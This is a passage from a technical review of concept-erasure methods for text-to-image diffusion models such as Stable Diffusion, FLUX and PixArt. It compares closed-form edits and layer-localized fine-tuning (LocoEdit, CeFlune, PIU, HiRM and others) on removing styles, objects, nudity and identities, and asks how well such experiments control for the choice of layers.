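This is the Diff-QuickFix formula transposed, because the vectors are now rows. The paper defines a $Y_{\text{orig}}$ that the solution does not use, but it never defines $Y_{\text{target}}$. The objective makes clear that $Y_{\text{target}}$ must be the target prompts passed through the *old* weights. If both sides used the new weights, the edit would only have to give the two prompts the same output, and it could do so by moving both. In the two-dimensional example, "Van Gogh" would move to $(0.52, 0.48)$ and "painting" to $(0.48, 0.52)$, so every ordinary painting would take on about half of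 Van Gogh's style.

The same formula gives the new value matrix. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for all models. They edited two of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, three in version 2.1 and up to five of the 70 in SD-XL. They chose two for version 1.5 because swapping the prompt in more than two layers did not further lower the CLIP score for Van Gogh's style.

An edit changes less than the prompt swap used to locate the layers. The swap replaces the vectors of all tokens, including those after "Gogh", which can also carry information about the painter. LocoEdit fits its new matrices to only one token per prompt. The edit affects the other tokens only to the extent that their vectors overlap with that token's vector, so some overlap is useful here.

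On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit matched Diff-QuickFix and the fine-tuned erasers at removing styles. It updated facts better than Diff-QuickFix but was slightly worse at removing objects. Basu and colleagues explain that it changes certain features of an object instead of the whole object, which they consider enough for trademarked characters. A partial change is reasonable for R2D2, where a generic robot is acceptable, but not for content that should not appear at all. Styles were also harder to remove from the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL, where CLIP scores dropped less than on version 1.5.

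Both edits did little harm to ordinary prompts. The researchers combined 80 everyday objects with four places and measured how well the pictures matched these 320 prompts (the scores here are multiplied by 100):

| Edit | After erasing a style | After erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

LocoEdit's style edit cost almost nothing. But like COCO captions, these prompts would not reveal damage to other painters' styles.

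### Why the edit failed on DeepFloyd

DeepFloyd is the only model in the study where editing failed even though localization worked. Basu and colleagues used prompt swapping to find layers that controlled each concept, although the layers varied with the prompt. When they applied LocoEdit to these layers, the model produced meaningless images. They show this for Van Gogh's style and report the same for objects and facts.

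They suspect the text encoder is the cause. LocoEdit fits its edit to the last subject token, which suits CLIP, but DeepFloyd's T5 encoder can spread information about the painter across the whole prompt. Changing only the response to "Gogh" may therefore not be enough, while mapping all the tokens to new targets could destroy most of the prompt's meaning.

This explains why an edit might fail to remove a style, but not why the images became meaningless. If the edit were merely insufficient, DeepFloyd should still produce images in Van Gogh's style. Meaningless images suggest that the new matrices also disrupted the response to the rest of the prompt. That could happen if T5's vectors for different words in a prompt overlap strongly, since each vector contains information about the other words. The fixed $\lambda$ may also be a cause. Its effect depends on its size relative to the squared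 length of the input vectors, so a value that suits CLIP may be far too small for another encoder. Repeating the edit with larger values would easily test this.

### Results on newer models

These edits are harder to apply to current models. FLUX.1 uses both T5 and CLIP, and Diff-QuickFix changes only CLIP, which supplies a single summary vector. When Lee and colleagues tried Diff-QuickFix on FLUX.1 [dev] in 2026, the share of I2P pictures with nudity barely changed, from 4.49% to 4.44%. The edit did more against adversarial prompts, lowering the success rates of three versions of the Ring-A-Bell attack from about 88% to between 52% and 64%. T5 still passes the concept to the denoiser, which probably explains much of the limited effect. It can't explain all of it, because a different edit to the same CLIP encoder lowered the I2P figure to 3.23%.

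LocoEdit needs layers with separate key and value matrices that act on a fixed prompt embedding, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* by replacing the prompt swap with *zero-ablation*, which switches off part of the model and measures what is lost. They also tested Infinity, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by removing noise. The original localization still works on that model.

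The table shows how often a classifier failed to find the erased concept. The first column of figures is calculated from how often the classifier recognised the concept in the unedited model's images.

| Model and target | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| FLUX, styles | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Infinity-8B, styles | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% |
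| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% |
| FLUX, objects | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 3.6% | 88.7% | 75.4% |

After editing with LocoEdit, FLUX failed to produce the requested style 66.5% of the time, slightly less often than the unedited model. Neither LocoEdit nor UCE appears to have removed styles from FLUX. The test can detect removal, since Kumar and colleagues' own method, which replaces the layer through which text enters the model, reached 88.6%. LocoEdit had some effect on objects in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 but left most of them recognisable.

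The edit failed on DeepFloyd but worked well on Infinity, and both use a version of T5 as their text encoder, so T5 does not by itself make this kind of edit impossible. A more consistent pattern is that LocoEdit works poorly in models where the text representation changes from block to block, so that the edited matrices no longer receive the prompt embedding itself.

On FLUX, closed-form edits can work better at the layers where the text enters the model. When Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers but not the attention blocks, the erased object was still recognisable in 23.9% of images with UCE and 1.0% with the null-space edit. This approach needs no search for layers, but it does not work on every model. *GEM* (2026) reports that its researchers could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3, which combines the T5 and CLIP embeddings before projecting them. Kumar and colleagues,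 however, got a version running on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The edits are still fast. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, LocoEdit took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per concept, after 100 to 400 seconds to locate the layers once for each model. Speed would be most useful to a developer who receives removal requests one after another, but both LocoEdit and UCE deteriorated most in that setting. Their combined scores for removal and preservation dropped sharply as the researchers erased up to ten concepts in sequence, and less when they erased the same concepts together. The formula suggests that this happens because a joint edit fits all the pairs at once, while each later edit in a sequence treats the already edited matrix as the original and has no pair that protects the earlier erasures. In the two-dimensional example, if someone erased $(1, 0)$ first and $(0.8, 0.6)$ afterwards, the second edit would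 move the output for $(1, 0)$ again, by 80% as much as it moved the output for $(0.8, 0.6)$.

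## Fine-tuning only the located layers

A closed-form edit solves for one matrix at a time, so it works only where a linear formula describes the desired change. Fine-tuning lowers a loss in many small steps and can therefore change any layer, linear or not. The loss can also be computed on the model's final prediction, which lets a few selected layers learn to cancel what the rest of the model still contributes to the concept.

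### What training a few layers saves

At each step, the eraser computes the loss and updates only the located weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\, M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size. The mask $M$ is 1 for weights in the located layers and 0 for all others, which stay frozen. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ is low when the prompt for Van Gogh gives the same result as its replacement, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is low when other prompts give the same results as before fine-tuning. Some methods leave out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ and rely on the frozen weights to protect other concepts.

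Freezing weights saves memory because training with Adam, the usual optimizer, stores a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. A trained weight therefore takes about four times as much memory as a frozen one. Freezing saves less time, because the whole model usually still has to run at every step, and the gradient has to pass back through every layer between the loss and the earliest trained layer, including the frozen ones.

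Li and colleagues took these measurements for erasing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares their method, CeFlune, with ESD, SalUn, Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn. Forget-Me-Not trains on the attention from the image to the concept's name, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

| Method | Weights trained | Time | GPU memory | Parachute absent | CLIP score on COCO captions |
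|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 23.5% | 25.75 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7 million | 53 hours | 11.5 GB | 98.5% | 25.59 |
| CeFlune | 11 million | 36 minutes | 9.0 GB | 100% | 19.58 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 44 million | 53 seconds | 12.4 GB | 47.5% | 25.46 |
| SalUn | 430 million | 5 hours | 43.7 GB | 82.0% | 26.16 |
| ESD | 816 million | 3.5 hours | 15.7 GB | 90.0% | 25.09 |

CeFlune needed the least memory, but the number of trained weights is a poor predictor of training time. AdvUnlearn trained the fewest weights and took by far the longest, probably because it keeps searching for new adversarial prompts as it trains. Training can also damage the model even when most of it is frozen. CeFlune changed about 1% of the weights, but its images matched ordinary captions much less closely than those of any other method in the table.

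### Replacing an artist or a person

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used attention contribution to rank the 28 blocks of PixArt-α for each artist, and then trained only the top five. Their loss comes from Concept Ablation. They generate a picture $x$ from a replacement prompt, such as "a photo of a character running", and pair it with the prompt to erase, $c^*$, here "a photo of the Batman running". They then add noise $\epsilon$ to the picture and train the model to predict that noise from the prompt about Batman:

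$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The model gradually learns to treat "the Batman" as a name for any character. The loss has no term to preserve other concepts, so their protection depends largely on the 23 frozen blocks.

The researchers erased the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, choosing those PixArt-α reproduced best. They report the results in graphs, without exact figures. After 200 steps, the styles had faded about as much as with full fine-tuning, and related styles and general image quality had suffered less. Training was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. These gains are modest given that more than four fifths of the blocks were frozen, as expected if each step still runs the whole model.

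Fine-tuning five blocks might be enough to erase even a style like Van Gogh's, which only disappeared when about 12 blocks received a prompt without his name. Withholding his name from a block only removes what that block adds, while a trained block can also counteract what the others add. Averages over 30 artists don't show whether this happened for the styles spread across the most blocks.

Erasing a person is a different problem when the model doesn't identify people by name. *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) erased people from Arc2Face, a face generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A face recognition network called ArcFace turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and Arc2Face inserts these in place of one token in a fixed prompt about a photo of a person. Two photographs of the same person give similar but not identical numbers, so the erasure has to cover a region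 of possible inputs instead of a word.

To choose the layers, the researchers measured how well each cross-attention layer separates people. For the keys and values of a layer $\ell$, the separation is

$$S_\ell = \text{similarity}_{\text{same person}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{different people}}$$

where each term is an average cosine similarity. If photographs of one person give keys with a similarity of 0.9 and photographs of different people give 0.4, the separation is 0.5. Queries also depend on the noise and the denoising step, so for these the researchers measured only how much they differ between people. Separation was highest in the third down-block, the middle block and the first two up-blocks with cross-attention. PIU trains only the cross-attention layers in these blocks, which hold 4.29% of the model's weights.

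The restriction is mild, because PIU's chosen layers contain 37 million of the 44 million cross-attention weights. PIU also uses the same layers for every person, so its layer choice is fixed, though it is based on measurements rather than on the architecture alone. Those measurements show where the model's activations differ between people, not which layers are needed to draw a particular face.

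The loss adapts ESD. ESD moves the prediction for a concept past the prediction for an empty prompt, but in Arc2Face even the empty prompt corresponds to a generic face. PIU uses another person, the *anchor*, instead. With $\epsilon^*$ for the frozen original model, $c_f$ for the person to forget and $c_a$ for the anchor, the edited model's prediction for $c_f$ should match

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon^*(c_a) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(c_f) - \epsilon^*(c_a)\bigr]$$

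If the original predictions were 3 for the person and 1 for the anchor, $\eta = 0$ would make the target 1, and $\eta = 1$ would make it −1, on the far side of the anchor. A second term, weighted by 10, keeps the predictions for other people unchanged.

A test on ten people shows why the method needs both the preservation term and a positive $\eta$. The test used ArcFace to measure how similar the generated faces were to the people they were supposed to show. Training only to match the anchor lowered the similarity from 0.76 to 0.25 for the erased person, but also from 0.73 to 0.41 for everyone else, because other faces began to look like the anchor. Adding the preservation term raised it to 0.72 for everyone else, but also to 0.56 for the erased person. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1.5 then lowered it to 0.30 for the erased person and only to 0.71 for everyone else.

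The anchor must be neither too similar to the target, which would leave little to change, nor so different that the faces become distorted. The researchers chose people whose ArcFace similarity to the target was about 0.2. They then erased 50 people, one at a time, and compared PIU with UCE, with SISS, which removes the influence of particular training images, and with WID, an earlier method for removing identities:

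| Method | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU and WID removed people about equally well, but WID also changed everyone else's face. WID has no preservation term, which probably explains much of this difference. A similarity of 0.31 to the erased person is closer to complete removal than it looks, because the anchor itself has a similarity of about 0.2.

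### Training a block without the rest of the model

Training takes much less compute if the loss compares the trained block's output with a target, because the rest of the model then doesn't have to run. But it is hard to decide what the block should output once the concept is gone. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin et al., 2026) gets this target from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a layer's output as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and can turn the list back into an output. Because each feature is rarely active, many correspond to something recognisable, such as nudity or a cartoon style.

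The experiments mainly used SDXL-Turbo, a version of SD-XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders for four of its blocks. Each of these blocks is one of the groups of ten cross-attention layers that the B-LoRA and InstantStyle experiments tested in SD-XL, so training one block still means training a considerable part of the network.

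The researchers compared 50 prompts that contain the concept with prompts that don't. Within each block, let $A_f$ be the average activation of feature $f$ with the concept and $B_f$ its average without. The score is the difference between the feature's shares of the block's total activation:

$$s_f = \frac{A_f}{\sum_g A_g} - \frac{B_f}{\sum_g B_g}$$

A feature that accounts for 6% of the activation with the concept and 1% without it scores 0.05. The method selects the block containing the highest-scoring feature, along with every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as much. Suppressing a single feature in `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` was enough to remove nudity from example pictures, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough alone to remove them. Choosing the block by its highest-scoring feature works well when one feature dominates,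 but it ignores anything the other three blocks contribute.

To construct the training target, the researchers reverse the selected features instead of just switching them off. For nudity, they multiply the top feature by −8. If that feature scores 0.05, one that scores 0.03 gets a proportionally smaller factor, −4.8, and one that scores 0.008 stays as it is. The autoencoder turns the altered list back into a block output, $y$. For prompts without the concept, $y$ is the block's ordinary output. The researchers record each block input $x$ with its target $y$ and train the block, $f_\theta$, on these pairs:

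$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \lVert f_\theta(x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{\neg c}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\neg c}} \lVert f_\theta(x) - y \rVert^2$$

$D_c$ holds the pairs with the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ those without it. Training took 670 seconds, compared with 1,250 for training the same block through the whole model. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder. However, the loss can't measure what later layers do with the new output, so if they still produce the concept, training will not correct it.

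The next table shows how often a classifier failed to find each concept in SDXL-Turbo's pictures.

| Concept | One step: unedited | One step: edited | Four steps: unedited | Four steps: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 97.6% |
| Van Gogh's style | 57.7% | 95.9% | 7.7% | 62.5% |
| Church | 1.6% | 84.4% | 0.8% | 70.4% |
| Parachute | 1.6% | 45.6% | 2.0% | 46.0% |

With one step, the average rose from 17.8% to 80.0%, while the best earlier method reached 43.7%. Parachutes still appeared in more than half of the pictures. Parachutes and churches have more features than nudity and Van Gogh do, and those features are more scattered. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder separates parachutes less cleanly. The one-step result for Van Gogh overstates the effect of the edit, because the unedited model already failed to show his style in most one-step pictures.

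Xiahou and colleagues measured collateral damage by computing the FID between the edited and original models' pictures for prompts without the concept. The FID averaged 29.8 in one-step generation, compared with 27.3 for ConceptPrune and 21.2 for UCE, both of which erased far less. The method also worked on SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the concept was absent from 89.2% and 95.4% of pictures on average.

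Erasing nudity sometimes removed the whole person. Unlike an anchor or a replacement prompt, reversing a feature doesn't specify what should replace the erased concept. A factor closer to zero than −8 reduces this problem but also weakens the erasure.

Training separate blocks makes it easy to combine erasures. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks, so the researchers could put both trained blocks into one model without further training. Each concept stayed as thoroughly erased as before, but FID got worse. Churches and parachutes were in the same block, so the researchers had to train it twice in a row, and the share of pictures without a church fell from 80% to 64%.

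### Choosing single linear modules

CeFlune selects much smaller parts of the model, called *linear modules*, each of which is a single weight matrix with its bias. To score the modules, Li and colleagues run the model with a prompt such as "parachute" and again with an empty prompt, then select the modules that behave differently. They took the idea from brain imaging, which compares activity during a task with activity at rest.

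For a list of activations $h$, the score is roughly

$$\psi(h) \approx \frac{\sum_n |h_n|}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

multiplied by the share of activations that are not practically zero. A module's response is $\psi$ of its output minus $\psi$ of its input. Despite the comparison with brain activity, this doesn't measure how strongly a module responds. Doubling every activation leaves $\psi$ unchanged. It measures how evenly the activity is spread: four equal activations score 2, while one activation and three zeros score 0.25.

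The researchers record this response at every denoising step, average it over 60 random seeds, and use a rank correlation to compare the sequences with and without the concept. CeFlune freezes the module if the response rises and falls in a similar order in both sequences, and trains it if the correlation is not statistically significant. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, this selected six of 264 modules for training.

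This rule can miss relevant modules and select irrelevant ones. A module whose response to "parachute" was much higher at every step would keep the same order of steps and stay frozen. A module whose response was mostly noise would show no correlation, and CeFlune would train it. Averaging over many seeds reduces the noise, but the selection changed considerably with the number of seeds. On average, the 30-seed and 60-seed selections shared 75% of all modules that appeared in either one. Concepts from different categories also shared up to 71% of their selected modules, so many of these modules are not specific to one concept.

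The loss has four terms. Let $p_c$ and $p_\varnothing$ be the original model's predictions for the concept and for the empty prompt, $\Delta = p_c - p_\varnothing$ the direction of the concept, and $\tilde p$ the edited model's prediction for the concept. As in ESD, the target $p^* = p_c - \eta\Delta$ lies beyond the empty-prompt prediction. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl[1 - \cos(\tilde p, p^*)\bigr] + 3\,\bigl[1 - \cos(\tilde p_\perp, p_{c\perp})\bigr] + \cos(\tilde p - p_\varnothing, \Delta) + 0.1 \sum_l (\tilde a_l - a_l)^2$$

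The subscript $\perp$ marks the part of a prediction perpendicular to $\Delta$. The term with $p^*$ turns the prediction away from the concept, and the term with $\perp$ preserves everything unrelated to the concept's direction. The third term penalizes any remaining movement towards the concept, which the first two may not penalize because they compare only directions. The last term makes each selected module's response to the concept, $\tilde a_l$, match the original module's response to the empty prompt, $a_l$, after adjusting the responses for the module's size. None of the terms uses a prompt for another concept, so training does not directly protect Monet when the target is Van Gogh.

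Li and colleagues erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, one at a time. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of pictures without the concept rose from 14.2% to 96.8%, and the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 25.75 to 24.57. Most of that fall came from erasing parachutes, which lowered the score to 19.58. The other five erasures averaged 25.57. On Stable Diffusion 3, the share without the concept rose from 31.4% to 96.8% and the score fell only from 25.37 to 24.83, with no similar outlier. The share reached 93.2% on FLUX, but only 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on SD-XL. Concepts erased with this method were harder to bring back than those erased with the eight other methods that the researchers attacked.

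After CeFlune erased Van Gogh's style, the classifier failed to find the requested style in 22.8% of pictures for five other painters, up from 6.2% before the erasure. ESD's failure rate was higher, at 37.0%. But CeFlune lowered the CLIP score for the same prompts from 31.54 to 24.93, while ESD lowered it only to 29.05. CeFlune's pictures therefore kept a recognisable style more often than ESD's but matched the full prompts less well.

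The researchers erased five concepts from one model by training the modules selected for all five together. On average, 83.9% of images did not contain the erased concept, compared with 96.2% when each concept was erased separately. Erasure was least effective for nudity (65%) and churches (67%).

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for *Concept Acupuncturist*. After ESD erased parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues found no parachute in 90% of images, and Xiahou and colleagues found none in 58%. For ConceptPrune, the figures were 93.5% and 26%. The two groups used different prompts and classifiers, which can apparently affect the results more than the choice of erasure method.

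### Training an early layer towards a late target

Diff-QuickFix, which changes the output of the text encoder's first self-attention layer, worked for styles and objects but damaged the model when the target was nudity. Lee and colleagues first tried a stronger version, training the first encoder block to turn nudity prompts into random vectors. On 931 prompts from I2P, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. With Diff-QuickFix, 7.1% of pictures had nudity and the CLIP score was 0.273.

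They explain this by what the early layers represent. Earlier research on text encoders found that these layers hold a loose collection of partial features, which the later layers combine into a complete meaning. Many concepts share these partial features, so changing them also affects prompts unrelated to nudity.

Their method, HiRM, therefore trains the first block but measures the loss at the last one. The other 11 blocks stay frozen, and the gradient passes back through them. Let $h_j^{(L)}$ be the last block's output for token $j$ of a prompt with the concept, and $T$ the number of tokens. The loss is

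$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \bigl\lVert h_j^{(L)} - g_j \bigr\rVert^2$$

One version, HiRM-R, uses random vectors as the targets $g_j$. The other, HiRM-S, uses the original encoder's output for a replacement prompt. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so the researchers take pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtract the difference between their encoder outputs from the output for the nudity prompt.

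HiRM measures its loss at the last block, so the first block can change in any way that produces the right final output and doesn't have to overwrite features used for other prompts. This also places the loss close to the embeddings that the denoiser receives. Training uses only 1.6 GB of memory because it doesn't involve the U-Net. HiRM has no preservation term.

The late target made a clear difference for nudity but hardly any for styles and objects. The first four columns show results on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and the last two show the nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

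| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | I2P pictures with nudity | CLIP score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | – | 17.8% | 0.315 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% | 2.0% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% | 1.0% | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 0.7% | 0.306 |

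A closed-form edit that takes less than a second works about as well as training for erasing a painter's style. But for nudity, HiRM-S left about a third as many unsafe images as Diff-QuickFix and did much less damage to images generated from ordinary prompts.

HiRM has the same weakness as Diff-QuickFix on models that also use T5. When Li and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3, the six target concepts were absent from 35.2% of pictures, barely more than the 31.4% for the unedited model. On FLUX, HiRM works better when added to an eraser that changes the denoiser. Adding HiRM-R to Concept Ablation lowered the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 1.83% to 1.11%, and adding it to EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX, lowered it from 2.64% to 1.57%. CLIP scores on COCO captions stayed the same.

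Combining two edits can still cause damage that neither causes alone. Lee and colleagues took a U-Net from which another method, SPEED, had erased 50 celebrities and paired it with a text encoder from which HiRM-S had erased nudity. The celebrities stayed erased, but accuracy for the people the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

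## Whether located layers beat fixed, random or all layers

Most results for located layers come from complete erasure methods, each with its own loss and training schedule. CeFlune removed parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training six located modules, but the same loss might also have worked on six other modules. Testing whether localization helps requires keeping the loss and training schedule the same and changing only the layers.

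Few experiments test whether editing the located layers works better than editing other sets of layers, and most of those compare the located layers with the whole model. This is a weak test of localization because editing fewer weights can reduce collateral damage regardless of which weights are edited.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an eraser removes Van Gogh's style by training five of a model's 28 blocks in one run and all 28 in another, and the five-block run does less damage to Monet's style. This could be because the search found the right five blocks, because training any five blocks does less damage than training all 28, or because the learning rate suits five blocks but is too high for 28.

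Training five random blocks would help to separate these explanations. The random blocks should contain as many weights as the located ones, and the test should be repeated with several random sets, since one set could do well by chance. A random set of five from the 28 blocks would share less than one block with the located set on average, so the two sets would be mostly different. The five lowest-scoring blocks would be a more extreme control. If they work as well as the top five, the score is of little use for choosing which blocks to train.

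Layers located for a different concept are another useful control. If training the blocks located for Picasso removes Van Gogh's style as cleanly as training the blocks located for Van Gogh, one search per model is enough.

The learning rate needs separate tuning for each choice of layers because of how Adam works. Adam rescales the gradient of every weight, so each trained weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\gamma$ per step, however small its gradient. After $s$ steps, the total change in $N$ trained weights is at most about

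$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \approx \gamma\, s\, \sqrt{N}$$

With the same learning rate and number of steps, training 28 equal blocks can therefore move the model about 2.4 times as far as training five. A run that moves the model further can erase more and do more damage. In a closed-form edit, the penalty $\lambda$ similarly controls how much each layer changes.

A comparison of layer choices also has to consider removal and preservation together. If one run removes 90% of a style and damages other styles by 2%, while another removes 98% and damages them by 5%, it is unclear which choice of layers is better. It would help to know how much the second run had damaged other styles when it had removed 90% of the target style.

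What a win for the located layers means depends on the alternative:

| Located layers do better than | What this supports |
|---|---|
| All layers | Editing fewer layers helps |
| Random layers with as many weights | It matters which layers one edits |
| The lowest-scoring layers | The localization score says something about where to edit |
| Layers located for another concept | Each concept needs its own search |
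| A good fixed layer choice | Localization is worth the extra work |

The next table grades the comparisons that keep the eraser the same and vary the layers. None of them meets every condition.

| Experiment | Located layers | Alternative | Equal number of weights | Learning rate tuned for each choice | Random or low-scoring layers | Preservation compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 | first self-attention layer of the text encoder | each of the other 11 | yes | no training | 11 low-scoring layers | no |
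| Basu and colleagues, 2024 | a few cross-attention layers | all cross-attention layers | no | no training | no | no |
| Zarei and colleagues | 5 of 28 blocks | all 28 blocks | no | one rate reported | no | yes |
| Cancino Estrada and colleagues | 37 million cross-attention weights | all 44 million | nearly | no | no | yes |
| Cancino Estrada and colleagues | 37 million cross-attention weights | whole network, 900 million | no | no | no | yes |

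### One text-encoder layer against eleven

The 2023 experiment on the text encoder has the best controls. Basu and colleagues applied Diff-QuickFix, their closed-form edit, to the equally sized output matrices of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers, one at a time. They then measured the CLIP score between the pictures and the concept they had tried to remove, averaged over objects, styles and facts. The score fell clearly only when they edited the first layer, which causal tracing had selected. After edits to the other layers, the pictures looked much like those from the unedited model.

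The comparison is good evidence that the choice of layer matters for this edit. It includes every low-scoring layer, so random draws would add nothing, but it covers only concept removal. Where the edit does almost nothing, it also does almost no damage, so preservation scores would mainly be useful for layers where the concept partly disappears.

The strength of the edit could explain some of the difference. For an input vector $k$, Diff-QuickFix makes a fraction $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2)$ of the requested change. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 91% if $k$ has a squared length of 1, but 9% if its squared length is 0.01. If later layers receive shorter vectors and $\lambda$ stays the same, the edit would hardly change those layers' outputs. Measuring how far each edit moved its layer's output would show whether this happened.

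Even if the edits were equally strong, the result would not support searching for a new layer for every concept. Tracing selected the same layer for objects, styles, colours and actions, so Diff-QuickFix in practice always edits one fixed layer, which its designers found by experiment. Each edit takes less than a second, so they could have skipped tracing and tried all 12 layers, and looking at the pictures would have led them to the same one.

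Such a direct search has an advantage over tracing because it tests the edit itself rather than a different intervention on the same layer. HOSE (2026) also tuned the strength of its edits at each depth by trial.

A traced layer can still be a poor place for some edits. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, tracing again pointed to the first self-attention layer, but Basu and colleagues found that Diff-QuickFix failed to edit some facts at that layer. LocoEdit, which applies the same kind of regression to located cross-attention layers, did better on those facts. This result only compares two located sites, not located layers with fixed, random or all layers.

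The results for HiRM do not show which block is best either, because HiRM and Diff-QuickFix both change weights in the encoder's first block. Comparing them mostly tests the training target.

### A few layers against all of them

For LocoEdit, Basu and colleagues compared editing the located layers with editing all the cross-attention layers. They report that editing only the located layers worked better for objects and facts, because editing all layers sometimes produced incorrect pictures. The evidence is a single figure with example pictures and no scores. The figure also leaves out styles, the most common target in their other experiments.

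Surprisingly, editing more layers gave worse results. If every layer responded to "R2D2" exactly as it used to respond to "robot", and nothing else changed, the model should draw an ordinary robot. The failures therefore suggest that the edits have side effects. Each edit also shifts the response to other words whose vectors overlap with the target's, and these errors can add up over many layers.

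This may be a problem with LocoEdit more than with editing all the layers. UCE also edits every cross-attention layer, but unlike LocoEdit, it includes pairs for the concepts to preserve. LocoEdit's penalty $\lambda$ was the same for every model, and a larger value might suit an edit to all layers better. The figure supports using LocoEdit on a few layers, but doesn't show that closed-form edits in general work better on a few layers.

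Zarei and colleagues' experiment on artists provides stronger evidence. Training the five top-ranked blocks of PixArt-α removed styles about as well as training all 28 and did less damage. The difference in damage is easier to interpret because removal was similar.

The paper gives one learning rate for unlearning, $10^{-4}$. At that rate, the full run could move the weights about 2.4 times as far in the same number of steps. A lower rate with longer training might have preserved more while still removing the style. The researchers also clipped the gradients, but this should not change the comparison much, because Adam rescales them afterwards.

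The experiment shows that editing five selected blocks can work better than editing 28. It does not show that the choice of blocks was responsible, because it did not include training five random blocks or the five with the lowest scores. Fine-tuning might work in many sets of five, since a trained block can learn to cancel what the other blocks contribute to the style.

The same paper also makes this kind of comparison for adding a concept. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, so that it can draw that subject in new settings. Zarei and colleagues compared training only the nine blocks they had located for the general category, here dogs, with training all 28. Training only the nine gave better results on every measure. The pictures followed the prompts more closely, other breeds kept their appearance, and FID was better.

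This makes it more plausible that training a few blocks is a good idea in general. But it also fits the simpler explanation that a model with fewer trainable weights is less likely to overfit a handful of photographs. If so, nine random blocks might give much of the same benefit.

### Whether the score finds the best blocks

One test by Zarei and colleagues compares their selected blocks with other sets of the same size, although it swaps prompts instead of editing weights. They gave a prompt without the artist's style to the six blocks of PixArt-α with the highest attention contribution. They then did the same for each of the 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first.

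| Blocks given the prompt without the style | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the highest attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best window of six adjacent blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The best window removed more of the style than the top-scoring blocks, which achieved about 84% of its drop in CLIP score and 86% of its drop in style similarity. Zarei and colleagues call the two approaches comparable and note that theirs is about 28 times faster. That speed is a reasonable argument for using their approach on a large model.

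Still, the attention contribution method could choose any six blocks, including those in the winning window, while each window had to consist of adjacent blocks. The method ranked other blocks higher, so the blocks where a painter's name contributes most are not necessarily the ones whose removal matters most. Part of the difference may be luck, because the best of 28 windows will tend to look slightly better than it is if the same pictures are used to choose and score it.

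The paper reports only the best window of six blocks. The average of the other 27 would show what an arbitrary window achieves. If that average drop in CLIP score were 0.005, the attention contribution method would be achieving most of the possible improvement over an arbitrary window, but if it were 0.018, almost any window would work about as well.

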